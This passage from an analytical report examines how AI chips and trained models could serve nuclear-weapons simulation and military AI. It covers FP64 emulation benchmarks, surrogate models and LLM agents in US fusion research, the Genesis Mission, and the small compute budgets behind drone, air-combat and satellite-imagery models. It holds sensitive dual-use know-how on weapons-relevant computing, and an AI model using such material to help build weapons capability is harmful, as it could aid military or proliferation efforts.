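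NVIDIA has also cut the speed of 8-bit integer arithmetic. It rates a server of eight B300s at 3 quadrillion such operations a second, compared with 72 quadrillion for eight B200s. On the B300 and Rubin, programmers therefore use FP8 for the small multiplications. Matsuoka counts three FP8 operations for each modulus plus one more, or 37 for 12 moduli. Dividing the FP8 speed by 37 gives a ceiling of about 135 teraflops for the GB300 and 473 for Rubin.

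### What emulation achieved in tests

Świrydowicz and colleagues timed the remainder-based version on three chips, multiplying square matrices of different widths. They used open-source software from RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. These are some of their results, with 16 moduli on the first two chips and 12 in FP8 on the GB300:

| Measured teraflops, emulated (native FP64 in brackets) | 1,024 wide | 4,096 wide | 32,768 wide |
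|---|---|---|---|
| MI355X | 6.7 (38.3) | 66.2 (65.5) | 134.4 (66.3) |
| B200 | 7.7 (27.1) | 73.8 (35.2) | 126.6 (36.1) |
| GB300 | 4.6 (1.05) | 30.8 (1.1) | 74.2 (1.1) |

On the MI355X and B200, emulation slows down small multiplications and speeds up only large ones. Splitting the matrices and reassembling the answer takes time, but doubling the matrices' width makes this overhead only four times larger, while the multiplication itself becomes eight times larger. On the GB300, emulation is faster at nearly every size because the chip's native FP64 speed is so low. For the largest matrices, emulation on the GB300 ran slightly faster than the H100's rated FP64 matrix speed.

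Emulation also needs more memory. Two matrices 40,960 entries wide, plus their product, take up about 37.5 gigabytes in FP64. Emulation with 16 moduli needed another 83 gigabytes, bringing the total to about three times the FP64 figure, and the B200 ran out of memory at that size. Emulation with FP8 needs even more. A laboratory whose simulation already fills the chips' memory would have to use more chips or make the problem smaller.

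With enough moduli, the emulated answers stayed close to native FP64, even for matrices that greatly magnify small errors. Unlike the native answers, they were also identical to the last digit on all three chips.

The scheme lost accuracy when a row mixed very large and very small entries. All entries in a row share one scale factor, so the small ones lose digits. If a row keeps sixteen decimal digits and one entry is 10 billion times larger than another, the smaller one keeps only six. Native FP64 avoids this by giving each number its own scale. To measure the effect, Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied the columns of one matrix by powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which leaves the true product unchanged. Native FP64 gave the same answer every time. The emulated answers lost accuracy even at modest factors and were plainly wrong once the factors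 reached about 17 billion in either direction. Physics codes handle quantities of very different sizes, so a programmer who switched to emulation would need to check for this problem or keep native FP64 for rows that mix large and small entries.

### How many simulations could use it?

The Ozaki scheme multiplies matrices, but most simulation codes spend their time on other operations. FP64 matrix multiplication dominates only one of the 11 programs that Świrydowicz and colleagues examined, presumably Linpack. They estimate that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing.

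The percentage is a rough judgement because the 11 programs weren't chosen at random and some are benchmarks that do no science. For weapons work, the choice of programs matters more than the percentage. CloverLeaf, Laghos and PENNANT simulate fast flows and shocks, Kripke and XSBench simulate particle transport, and TeaLeaf simulates heat conduction. All six are small public programs that imitate the structure of larger codes, and Livermore and Los Alamos wrote several of them. The programs don't contain the classified physics, but their patterns of arithmetic and memory use are the best public guide to how a weapons code would behave on an AI chip.

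Matsuoka, who directs RIKEN's supercomputing centre, is far more hopeful. He argues that programmers can recast most of the basic patterns in scientific codes as matrix multiplication. An update like the one in the heat example would become a multiplication by a small, fixed matrix. If the chip splits the numbers and reassembles the answer without sending the pieces out to memory, the extra arithmetic adds almost no time, because the program was waiting for memory anyway. The heat example needs only 4 teraflops to use data as fast as the B300's memory supplies it, and emulation can deliver up to 135.

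The two papers' findings therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. The AMD researchers counted the codes that could use emulation as they stand, while Matsuoka asks what would be possible if the codes were rewritten. His answer is a projection that depends on conditions he lists, including how efficiently a chip can convert each incoming number into remainders. Three NVIDIA researchers who reviewed the paper pointed out that an earlier version had left out the work of conversion. With it included, programs dominated by very sparse matrices (mostly zeros) do better on the B300's native FP64, slow as it is, unless someone makes the conversion more efficient.

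He also concedes most of the argument about the three-dimensional Fourier transform, which many physics codes use to break a pattern into waves. He expects the transform to take about five to seven times as long as the memory transfers alone would if a B300 emulates FP64 in software. That would still be somewhat faster than using the chip's native FP64.

Matsuoka leaves the full measurements to a later part of the series, so for now his estimates can only be checked against other people's numbers. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 74 teraflops on a GB300, which is 55% of his ceiling for that chip. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 200 teraflops, or 42% of his ceiling for it. Matsuoka attributes much of the Rubin gap to conversion overhead and thinks better software could close some of it. His inputs have also changed a lot. Versions of the paper up to July 2026 used an FP8 speed for Rubin less than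 a quarter of the official one.

Both sides have something to gain. AMD employs everyone who wrote the sceptical study, which ends by recommending "science-focused accelerators" such as AMD's own MI430X. But they criticise AMD's MI455X as well as Rubin, and they published their code. NVIDIA needs emulation to work because it put the technique on Rubin's specification sheet and, in October 2025, added it to its standard matrix software. Matsuoka doesn't work for NVIDIA, but RIKEN is developing Japan's next flagship supercomputer with NVIDIA and Fujitsu. The measured speeds are the firmest evidence, because anyone with the chips can rerun the tests, while the 10% figure and the projected ceilings deserve more doubt.

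A weapons laboratory that rewrote its code would also have to repeat much of the comparison with past tests before its designers trusted the new version.

### Sandia looks elsewhere

Even American weapons laboratories, which face no export barrier, have begun to worry about finding suitable chips. For a May 2026 Reuters report, Stephen Nellis visited Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, one of three US nuclear weapons laboratories along with Livermore and Los Alamos. Sandia's computers simulate, among other things, how hypersonic nuclear weapons would move through the atmosphere. The laboratory had bought chips from companies like NVIDIA and AMD for more than a decade, but its managers now faced a chip shortage and a shift in chip design towards AI. Steve Monk, who manages Sandia's high-performance computing team, called the outlook "a bit stressful". NVIDIA's Daniel Ernst told Nellis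 that the company remained committed to scientific computing.

Sandia has been testing an alternative from NextSilicon, an Israeli startup. Its Maverick-2 chip does FP64 in hardware and rearranges its circuits while a program runs to reduce the time spent moving data to and from memory. According to NextSilicon's *Spectra Supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories Achieves Full System Acceptance Under Vanguard* (2026), a test machine with 128 of these accelerators passed Sandia's acceptance tests in May. The tests included a simulation of moving atoms and the sparse-matrix benchmark on which El Capitan is so slow.

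After the chip passed, a decision was due in the autumn on whether to try it on problems much closer to real nuclear weapons work. Neither Sandia nor NextSilicon appears to have announced the outcome by early December 2026. James Laros, who leads the project at Sandia, told the Albuquerque Journal that prototypes like this one can take from six months to a couple of years, so the delay may mean little. Los Alamos has meanwhile started a separate, much smaller trial. NextSilicon said on 17 November that it had delivered four Maverick-2 accelerators there, and that researchers would use them to run simulation codes that support the laboratory's national security work.

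Sandia's managers described a risk to future supply, but they didn't report any weapons work that had stopped for lack of chips. Laros argued that a laboratory should never depend on a single technology, however good it is.

Los Alamos has chosen the Rubin GPU for its Mission supercomputer. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) emphasizes Vera, the ordinary processor that accompanies Rubin. The laboratory expects each Vera to run more than three times as fast as a processor in Crossroads, with over four times the memory per core. Its engineers worked with NVIDIA on memory bandwidth and support for irregular codes. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) links the purchase to the Genesis Mission, a government programme to combine the national laboratories'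 supercomputers with AI. Matsuoka reports that Genesis has named Ozaki emulation as its fallback for accurate FP64 work on AI hardware.

### Which simulations suit which AI cluster

An AI cluster from 2023 may be more useful to a weapons laboratory than one from 2025. The H100 has strong FP64 in both its general and its matrix units, so existing GPU codes run on it without emulation. Microsoft's Eagle, a cluster of H100s, reached two-thirds of its rated FP64 speed on Linpack. The H200 uses the same processor with larger and faster memory, so it should be better at simulations limited by memory speed. The United States now considers H200 sales to China case by case. The B200 and the MI355X also have strong FP64, and the MI355X is the fastest of the six chips in the table for general FP64. A laboratory with GPU versions of its codes could expect any of these four chips to run regular-grid simulations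 of airflow, shocks and heat well.

Rubin can run the same simulations, often faster. But it is no faster than the H100, which came out four years earlier, on programs that do many operations for each byte they move to or from memory.

The B300 and the MI455X run most of these codes poorly. The B300 is still faster than the H100 on programs that do less than about 0.4 operations per byte, because its memory is more than twice as fast. Solving equations with very sparse matrices is one example. For each non-zero entry, the chip typically fetches an 8-byte number and a 4-byte label for its position, then does one multiplication and one addition. That is 0.17 operations per byte, almost exactly what a B300 can sustain. El Capitan's own chips average only about 0.4 teraflops each on the sparse benchmark, well under the B300's peak of 1.3. The B300 also runs large dense matrix problems well, through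 emulation. Most of the shock, flow and transport kernels that the AMD researchers plotted fall between sparse and dense problems in operations per byte, and the B300 is a poor choice for them. An export rule that ranks chips by AI speed would nevertheless place it above the H100.

Some work needs little or no FP64. Simulations of moving atoms can often do most of their arithmetic in FP32, which holds about seven decimal digits. NVIDIA rates the B300 at 75 teraflops in that format, slightly more than the H100. Part of the research on ageing materials could therefore run on almost any AI cluster.

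Irregular codes are the hardest to move to an AI cluster. A GPU works best when thousands of units do the same thing to neighbouring numbers, but the codes bound for the GPU-free part of Mission do different things to numbers scattered across memory. A code written only for ordinary processors won't run on a GPU until someone rewrites it, but it can run on the ordinary processors that every AI cluster also contains. NVIDIA's standard Rubin rack holds 36 Vera processors alongside its 72 GPUs, so a company that buys the rack to train chatbots also gets the processor that Los Alamos helped design for its most difficult simulations.

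## Can trained AI models speed up weapons design?

Trained models already speed up some of the work behind weapons design. A neural network trained on a few thousand simulations can predict the result of another in a fraction of a second. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can set up simulations, run them and analyse the output, which might otherwise take a specialist days. Researchers at the US weapons laboratories have published measurements of the speedup from neural networks that predict simulation results, and estimates of the speedup from language models. Most of this work is on laser fusion, which shares much of its physics with weapons and is easier to publish. The laboratories have also announced much larger plans, usually without measurements.

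### How a surrogate model works

A surrogate model is a neural network that imitates a simulation. Engineers decide which features of a design may vary and how far. They choose a sample of designs spread over those ranges and run the full simulation on each. Latin hypercube sampling, a common way to spread the sample, divides each feature's range into as many intervals as there are sampled designs and uses every interval exactly once. The engineers then train the network on the designs and their simulation results.

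The engineers hold back some simulations to test the network. If it predicts those well, they use it to compare a very large number of new designs. Finally, they run the full simulation on the few that look best.

Suppose an aircraft company wants the wing shape with the least drag. To use illustrative numbers, one full simulation takes 1,000 GPU-hours (1,000 hours on one GPU, or one hour on 1,000 GPUs), so simulating 100,000 candidate shapes would take 100 million. The company could instead simulate 2,000 shapes, which takes 2 million GPU-hours, and use the results to train a network to predict drag. Training the network and running it on all 100,000 candidates adds very little. Simulating the best 50 as a check takes another 50,000 GPU-hours, so the total is 2.05 million, about 49 times less than simulating every candidate. On 10,000 GPUs, the job would take nine days instead of nearly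 fourteen months.

### When the saving disappears

The network itself costs so little that the comparison comes down to counting simulations. A surrogate saves computing only if

designs to compare > training runs + checking runs

If the company had only 2,000 designs to compare, the surrogate would save nothing, because simulating them all would take about as many GPU-hours. The 100 million GPU-hour baseline also overstates the surrogate's savings, since few engineers would simulate 100,000 shapes blindly. Optimisation software uses the results so far to choose each new shape. If it found a good wing after 300 simulations, the search would take 300,000 GPU-hours, about a seventh of what the surrogate took.

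Designs with more variables also require more simulation runs. If four numbers describe the wing, 2,000 runs cover the possibilities about as densely as a grid with six or seven values of each. If ten numbers describe it, the same runs are equivalent to a grid with barely two values of each, and the network has to estimate almost everything in between. If the company later wants an aircraft that flies faster than the speeds it simulated, it needs a new set of simulations.

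Surrogates are most useful when people need many predictions about the same family of designs, as weapons designers often do when they vary uncertain inputs. A surrogate that takes a hundredth of a second per prediction could evaluate all 59,049 combinations of three values for each of ten inputs in about ten minutes, provided its training runs covered all ten inputs well enough.

### Measured results from fusion research

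*Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing Systems* (Menon, Jekel and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate of this kind, built by a team from Livermore, Sandia and Los Alamos. The team studied how small ripples on a metal surface grow when a shock passes through. The same kind of growth can ruin the fuel capsule in a laser-fusion experiment. They trained a network on 1,024 simulations in which four numbers described the ripples. The network predicts the material's density across a two-dimensional image in about 10 milliseconds, while the simulation takes about 30 minutes. Its average error was below 5% on simulations held back from training. The team then ran full simulations, which confirmed the best region the surrogate had found.

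That is a speed-up of about 180,000 times, but the overall saving is much smaller, and for a single search there may be none. The 1,024 simulations used to build the surrogate add up to 512 hours of running time, although many can run side by side. Menon and colleagues then had AI agents search for the ripples that grow least, which took fewer than 40 predictions. Forty full simulations would have taken 20 hours, so building the surrogate took about 25 times as much simulation as that search would have needed without it. The surrogate saves time when it is reused enough. For example, the team also compared the agents with 100 runs of a standard optimisation method, and those runs would have been very slow with the full code.

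*Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from largely the same group, used a surrogate to design the fuel capsule itself. The team trained a network on about 3,000 simulations in which the thicknesses of five layers varied. An AI agent looked at plots of the network's predictions, proposed 20 new capsules, looked at the results and tried again. By the ninth round, all 20 capsules were above the threshold for ignition, the point at which the fusion fuel heats itself. The search used about 180 predictions, again far fewer than the number of training simulations. Shachar and colleagues accept that ordinary optimisation would also have worked, but they prefer the agent because a researcher can follow its reasoning and redirect it in plain language.

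Speed-up figures also depend heavily on what is timed. Both papers cite the same 2024 emulator, but Shachar and colleagues report that it takes two microseconds and the simulation takes five minutes, a ratio of 150 million, which is more than 800 times the ratio in the later paper. The two papers may have timed different simulations, or one may have included the delay of calling the network through other software. The difference hardly matters in practice, because almost all the computing goes into the training runs.

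For the fusion capsules, training the network took about an hour on four AMD chips of the type in El Capitan. Training a surrogate thus takes very little computing compared with running the simulations it learns from, so a laboratory without enough computing for simulations can't use a surrogate to make up for the shortage. It could, however, build up its sample of simulations over months and then reuse the trained network on a single chip for years.

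### Agents that run the simulations

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can act as well as write. Both fusion papers describe a system of agents called MADA (Multi-Agent Design Assistant). A scientist states a goal in ordinary English. One agent prepares the grid of cells, another submits the simulations to the supercomputer and watches for failures, and a third analyses the results and proposes the next designs. In the 2026 paper, the agents ran on commercial OpenAI models that the team had not retrained. The team supplied the specialist knowledge through instructions, manuals and a limited set of tools.

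In one trial the agents used the small shock code Laghos. They ran 20 designs, picked out the promising region and ran 20 more there. The whole study took about 40 minutes, and the best design scored 10% better than the starting one. Menon and colleagues estimate that an expert would typically need days for a comparable study, mostly for writing scripts, monitoring jobs and extracting numbers from files, but they did not time an expert on the same task.

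A larger trial used MARBL, a full production code, to study how a heavy fluid mixes with a lighter one. It had ten variables, two of which could take only whole-number settings. After a first sweep of 200 runs, the agents identified the two best designs, which differed in their whole-number settings. They proposed refining each design and running two smaller studies that swapped these settings between the two designs. One of the swaps produced the best result of the campaign in only 60 runs, with about 11% less mixing than the best of the 1,000 runs that refined the first design. The campaign took 1,800 runs of 10 to 15 minutes each.

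The agents were less reliable at pure optimisation. When the goal was to make the ripples grow as little as possible, all five attempts found the best answer, while many of the 100 standard runs got stuck on worse ones. When the goal was to make the ripples grow as much as possible, all five attempts settled on the same good design and missed the best one. Early versions that worked without supervision also wasted computing on badly chosen runs, so the team made the agents wait for approval before each new study.

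### The Genesis Mission and other announcements

The US government's main programme for this kind of work is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads. The department describes it mostly as a science programme, but Scoles (2026), in *Genesis is sold as AI for science*, counted seven challenges on nuclear weapons and national security among the first 26 it published. These include work on the US arsenal as well as detecting smuggled nuclear material and tracing its origin.

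By July 2026, the Genesis Mission's list of challenges had grown to 33. One of the new challenges is to speed up the design of weapons components with AI agents, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The Defense Department expected to contribute more than $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year and over $1.3 billion in the next. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reported that the Energy Department showed the shared platform in a pre-recorded video. The platform will offer commercial models, simulation agents and laboratory data. By October, Genesis had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). These funding and project figures don't measure how much faster design became.

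Los Alamos has gone furthest in applying a general-purpose model to weapons work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, after the machine moved to a classified network. Scientists at all three weapons laboratories share Venado. The announcement lists the study of ageing plutonium among its uses but gives no results.

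Joshua Keating visited Los Alamos in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. OpenAI staff had brought the model's weights there in locked briefcases, with an armed escort. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Keating he was surprised how quickly people came to depend on the model. Mike Lang, who directs its National Security AI Office, hoped that AI would help find explosives that are safer to handle and components that are cheaper to make. Heavy use is some evidence that scientists find the model helpful, but the improvements Lang described were still hopes.

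Venado is also a clear example of the indirect route to military use. A company had already trained the model for ordinary customers, so the laboratory needed only enough chips to run it.

The most concrete result so far is a test vehicle called Aires Tide. NNSA (2026) announced in June that its laboratories had designed it with AI and supercomputers and built it with 3D printing, "15 times cheaper and seven times faster" than by traditional manufacturing. In May they dropped it from 32,000 feet in two successful flight tests. The ratios are hard to interpret because NNSA does not describe the project it used for comparison or separate AI's contribution from that of 3D printing, which could account for much of the saving by itself. A test vehicle also doesn't have to meet the standards for a nuclear warhead.

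Other projects are at an earlier stage. NNSA's weapons office is paying Amazon's cloud company $10 million to test basic AI concepts on a classified system, according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*. The Department of Energy reports that researchers have used another agent, URSA, for fusion capsule design and materials discovery, and have since adapted it for the Genesis platform. Los Alamos is also buying Veritas, a machine that NVIDIA says is designed for scientific agents.

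NNSA relies so much on companies because private investment in AI is so large that the government "can no longer set the pace", the agency's head, Brandon Williams, said in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. He said the weapons programme had been the leading customer for the fastest computers for thirty years.

These results and plans are all American. They show what the methods can do in laboratories with excellent simulation codes and plenty of computing power, but they are poor evidence of how far Chinese weapons designers have progressed.

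### Where learned predictions fail

A surrogate is reliable only for designs like those in its training sample. Suppose the aircraft company trained its network on wings flying at 400 to 700 kilometres an hour. Closer to the speed of sound, shock waves form on the wing and drag rises steeply. The training sample contains no examples of this, so at 1,000 kilometres an hour the network would probably extend the gentle trend from lower speeds and give a precise-looking drag figure that is far too low. A simulation code at least solves the equations again for the new speed.

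Tests on held-back simulations can't show whether a surrogate model fails outside its training range, because those simulations come from the same range. Menon and colleagues measured an average error of under 5% inside their surrogate's training range, and they warn that it may do poorly outside it. The ageing parts and new materials that weapons designers most need to study often fall outside the training range.

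Searching for the shape with the lowest predicted drag favors shapes whose drag the network underestimates, even within the training range. If the network's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3%, the largest underestimate among 100,000 shapes would be about 13%. The top-ranked shape is therefore quite likely to be one that the network has overrated. Engineers run full simulations of the best candidates mainly for this reason, and they can add the shapes that perform worse than predicted to the training sample to improve the next version of the network.

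Checking a network's results against full simulations can reveal the network's mistakes, but not errors in the simulation code itself. If the code gets the pressure of an explosion wrong by 10%, a surrogate trained on it will learn the wrong pressure. Shachar and colleagues write that before an experiment on their capsule designs, they would still have to calibrate the model against measurements, estimate its uncertainty, allow for known differences between the code and reality, and compare its predictions with new experimental results. One possible method is to train the network on simulations and then adjust it with a small amount of experimental data.

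For nuclear weapons, the decisive data come from a small number of explosive tests. The United States has conducted the most, but its tests provide only about as many examples as the ripple surrogate needed for four variables. The records are also secret. Keating reported that Los Alamos keeps some of its most sensitive nuclear data on magnetic tapes, away from any accessible network. Under Genesis, the department plans to have AI search its archive of old experiments and weapons tests, according to Scoles. This could make the records more useful to the country that owns them.

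Certification is the hardest standard to meet. The people who certify a warhead need to know how far a prediction could be from the truth, and an average error can hide a few very large ones. They can check a simulation code by halving the width of its cells and seeing whether the answer changes. Surrogates have no equally simple check. Training a second network and comparing the two helps somewhat, but both may be wrong in the same way if they learned from the same simulations.

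Civilian nuclear engineers face a similar problem and have so far given AI a limited role. Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory builds the reference models that regulators use to evaluate a new reactor in Wyoming. In Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), he estimated that AI gets him "between 70 and 90% of the way there". The expert has to check the result and remains responsible for it. In a related project on heat in nuclear fuel, the language model will connect established programs and catch common errors, but the researchers won't let it invent methods.

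### Saving experts' time

Despite these limits, AI can save a great deal of work. An agent can prepare grids, submit jobs and tabulate results while the trusted code computes the physics, so the agent's mistakes are more likely to waste a run than to corrupt an answer. Harter uses AI to draft safety and regulatory documents in a fraction of the usual time, and an expert can check a draft faster than write one.

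Programming may be the use of AI models that matters most for export controls. Weapons codes are hard to run on new AI chips largely because the codes have to be rewritten, and Grider told Keating that he hoped to get out of "the code business" altogether. If language models do most of the rewriting, a laboratory could use a wider range of chips, though it would still have to check the new code against past tests.

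The share of a programme's time that faster design studies save depends on how long the rest of the work takes. In a hypothetical ten-year programme, with two years of design studies and eight of experiments, production and certification, making the design studies ten times faster would save 1.8 years, or 18%. To save more than two years, AI would have to speed up the other work too, which is presumably why Genesis also covers production and experiments.

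The benefit also depends on having experts. At Livermore, specialists connected the agents to the codes, set the permitted ranges and decided which studies should get computing time. A country with few experienced designers could gain the most from an automated assistant but is the least able to notice its mistakes. Established laboratories could develop a milder version of this problem. Earl Lawrence, chief scientist at Los Alamos's National Security AI Office, told Keating that laboratories will have to plan how they train young scientists, who used to learn by doing the routine work that AI now does.

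AI agents don't reduce a laboratory's need for simulation chips, and may increase it. When a study takes staff an afternoon instead of a week, scientists can request many more studies, and each one adds hundreds of runs to the supercomputer's queue.

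## What other military models can be trained, and on how many chips?

The computing power needed to train a militarily useful model varies by a factor of tens of millions. Training a network to steer an interceptor drone takes an afternoon on a single graphics card made for video games. A Chinese satellite company used 16 data-centre chips for five months to train models that analyse satellite images. Training the largest general-purpose models, which can write software and find weaknesses in computer networks, takes clusters of ten thousand chips or more.

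### Pilots trained in simulation

A control policy is a neural network that converts a vehicle's sensor readings into the vehicle's next move. Developers usually train one by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in a simulator. At first the network's moves are more or less random. The training software scores the results, for example by giving points for catching a target and a penalty for crashing, then adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring moves more likely. It repeats this over millions or billions of simulated steps.

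These networks can be tiny. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes drones that chase another drone and catch it in a net. The two sides trained against each other for 10 billion simulated steps on one NVIDIA RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. The paper gives a training time of about five and a half hours, though the simulation speed it reports implies about eight. Each policy has two layers of 256 units, so the largest grid of weights holds only 65,536 numbers. Running for eight hours at NVIDIA's rated FP32 speed of about 83 teraflops, the card would have performed 2.4 × 10^18 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations is about 40 million times larger.

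A policy that works in a simulator may fail outdoors, where air, motors and cameras behave slightly differently. *HyperDrone* (2026), a project with no stated military purpose, tested this on a small scale with a modest task, turning a drone to keep it facing a target. Training the camera-based policy took about four hours on an RTX 5090, and its developers say a much cheaper card could do it in 15. The policy then tracked the target on a real drone without further training on real flights, even with a chair and a ladder also in view.

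Fighter combat involves longer sequences of decisions but still doesn't need a large cluster. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents a free simulator for combat beyond visual range, in which pilots fire missiles at aircraft they can see only on radar. Tan works at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an. Every 0.4 seconds, a neural network chooses a change of heading, altitude and speed and decides whether to fire. A conventional autopilot moves the control surfaces, so the network doesn't first have to learn to fly.

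On a 16-core desktop processor, the simulator ran a one-on-one fight 104 times faster than real time. Test runs with two aircraft on each side lasted about 22.5 million steps, or three and a half months of simulated combat. At the speed Sun and Tan measured for fights of that size, one copy of the simulator would need about 44 hours to simulate one run, plus time to adjust the network.

A policy trained only on the F-16 won 53% of its one-on-one fights against an opponent that followed fixed rules. It also won an average of 45.5% in four aircraft it had not been trained on, when the autopilot had the right settings for each. With the F-16's settings, that average fell to 13%. Sun and Tan warn that their radar and missile models are simplified and that electronic warfare is incomplete, so these win rates are weak evidence of performance in real combat.

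An air force could replace the public figures with secret data on real radars and missiles, which would probably slow its simulator. But even if each step took 1,000 times longer, 1,000 copies of the simulator running on ordinary processors could finish the same number of steps in about two days. Accurate knowledge of the enemy's equipment would be harder to get than the computing power.

Army units might train policies in the field. *AGAMOTTO* (2026) describes a planning tool that recreates a tactical situation in a simulator and trains policies there to generate possible courses of action. Its developers used an off-the-shelf desktop computer with an RTX 5090, priced at $4,000 to $5,000, to represent what a unit could run locally. They have not yet tested whether the tool saves users time or effort.

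### Sixteen chips and the Jilin-1 satellites

Image recognition usually takes more computing, because the networks are larger and must work in every kind of landscape, light and season. The best-documented recent case with a military connection comes from Chang Guang Satellite Technology. The company operates Jilin-1, China's largest constellation of commercial imaging satellites, with more than 150 satellites according to The Wall Street Journal. In July 2025 its researchers described a family of five image models, the largest with 1.1 billion weights (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, *CGEarthEye*, 2025).

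The team trained the models on 15 million satellite images without human labels. The software makes several versions of each image by cropping it, changing its colours or hiding parts of it. For locations in China, it also uses pictures of the same place taken in other seasons. One copy of the network, called the teacher, processes large crops of the original. A second copy, the student, processes the smaller or altered versions, and training adjusts the student to bring its output closer to the teacher's. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. The outputs can match only if the network responds to whatever stays the same across the versions, such as the outline of a building.

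A developer can then add a small network on top and train it on labelled examples of one kind of object. Yi and colleagues did this for construction cranes, using about 25,000 labelled images. In the sampled areas of a Shenzhen district, their system found 83% of the cranes, and 95% of its detections were correct. An older detector found 75% of the cranes. The same method works for other objects, and one of the public test sets the team used includes aircraft and ships.

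The work took 150 days on 16 NVIDIA A800 chips. NVIDIA rates the A800 at 312 teraflops in 16-bit formats. If the chips sustained 40% of that, a reasonable assumption for a well-run job, the total was:

16 chips × 312 × 10^12 operations per second × 0.4 × 12.96 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 operations

That is about 4,000 times fewer than 10^26 operations, which would take the same 16 chips roughly 1,600 years. The 150 days may cover all five models, in which case the largest took less time. The whole job would cost about $115,000 at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. On paper, two Blackwell Ultra chips have about the same combined 16-bit speed as the 16 A800s.

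The A800 is a version of the A100 that NVIDIA made for China. According to Clubic's *Seize puces NVIDIA ont entraîné l'IA d'un satellite acheté par l'Iran*, NVIDIA cut the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second to stay under a US limit. Slower links hardly matter for a model this small, because its 1.1 billion weights take up only 2.2 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, which the chips can exchange in a few hundredths of a second.

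Running the trained model also takes little computing. It processes images in tiles of 518 by 518 pixels, each covering about 0.15 square kilometres at the resolution of the training images. The world's land surface would fill about a billion tiles, and the largest model needs about 3 trillion operations for each. The 16 chips used for training could therefore process images of all the land on Earth in roughly three weeks, if they ran as efficiently as they did in training.

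### From Jilin-1 to Iran

In April 2026, the Financial Times reported on leaked Iranian military documents about a satellite called TEE-01B, in a story carried by the Irish Times as *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026). According to the documents, the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards agreed in September 2024 to pay about $36.6 million for control of the satellite, which was already in orbit. The deal included software and access to ground stations outside Iran. According to logs, the satellite photographed Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 13, 14 and 15 March 2026, around the time of an Iranian strike that damaged five US refuelling planes. It also monitored a base in Jordan and other sites in the region.

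The satellite's main advantage was its sharper images. It can pick out details about half a metre across, compared with about 5 metres for Iran's best previous military satellite, so a 40-metre aircraft appears about 80 pixels long instead of eight.

Accounts differ on who built and sold the satellite. The Financial Times named another Chinese company, Earth Eye, as the builder. CNBC, which connected the satellite to the AI chips in early December 2026, reported that Chang Guang built it and sold it to the Guards. Kharon, a research firm that studies sanctions and corporate ownership, found that Earth Eye commissioned the satellite and Chang Guang built it, which would explain why both names appear.

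In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on sanctions it imposed on 8 May, the US State Department accused Earth Eye of supplying satellite imagery to Iran, and Chang Guang of collecting images of US and allied bases in response to Iranian requests. The Moscow Times' *Китай передал Ирану спутниковые снимки перед ударом по базе США в Иордании* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, citing US officials, that Chinese companies gave Iran high-resolution images before and after a missile attack on the base in Jordan on 17 July. The attack killed three US soldiers. China's Foreign Ministry called the Financial Times report untrue, according to Mint.

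None of this shows that CGEarthEye played a part in the strikes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*, CNBC did not show that the satellite used any AI, and CGEarthEye is not the kind of software that runs on board. A company can also sell a satellite without supplying a model with it. Business Today reports that CNBC itself found it unclear whether the model had processed the images. The order of events is also uncertain, because Yi and colleagues don't give the dates of their 150 days.

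The Guards may not have needed the model either. An analyst with a half-metre image of a known air base can count the planes by eye. Software like this helps most when there are too many images for people to search, as there are at Chang Guang. In a stock exchange filing quoted by Mint, the company wrote that its detection technology helps build "a global database of key military targets". If the State Department is right that Chang Guang collected images for Iran with its own satellites, it is more plausible that the company used its AI on those images than on images from TEE-01B, but no public document shows that it did.

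NVIDIA told CNBC that the A800 is four generations old, that it stopped selling the chip after the United States restricted it in 2023, and that its deliveries in China followed US rules. Those rules allowed sales to commercial customers for parts of 2022 and 2023, but not to military users. Nobody has established when Chang Guang got its chips. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he did not know how Chang Guang had got them and promised to look into it.

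The case is strong evidence that a company can train a useful image model on very few old chips, but only weak evidence that those chips helped Iran hit anything. Another Chinese firm, MizarVision, is more closely linked in public to using AI to track US forces. It said it had used AI to follow American bombers flying from a British base, although The Wall Street Journal could not verify this. Someone in China's private defence industry told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the firm uses AI to analyse public Western images and probably buys Jilin-1 images as well. It is not known what hardware MizarVision uses. The State Department sanctioned the firm on the same day as Chang Guang.

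### Adapting a language model

Training a capable language model from scratch takes far more computing than CGEarthEye did, but a military can instead fine-tune a published model, which means training it further for a short time on specialised text. EdgeRunner AI, an American company that makes AI systems for military laptops and other local devices, did this with gpt-oss-20b, a model with about 20 billion weights that OpenAI had published (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025, *EdgeRunner 20B*).

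Other language models wrote most of the training material. One summarised each military document, another used the summary and a piece of the document to write questions and answers, and a third checked the results. This produced 1.6 million records.

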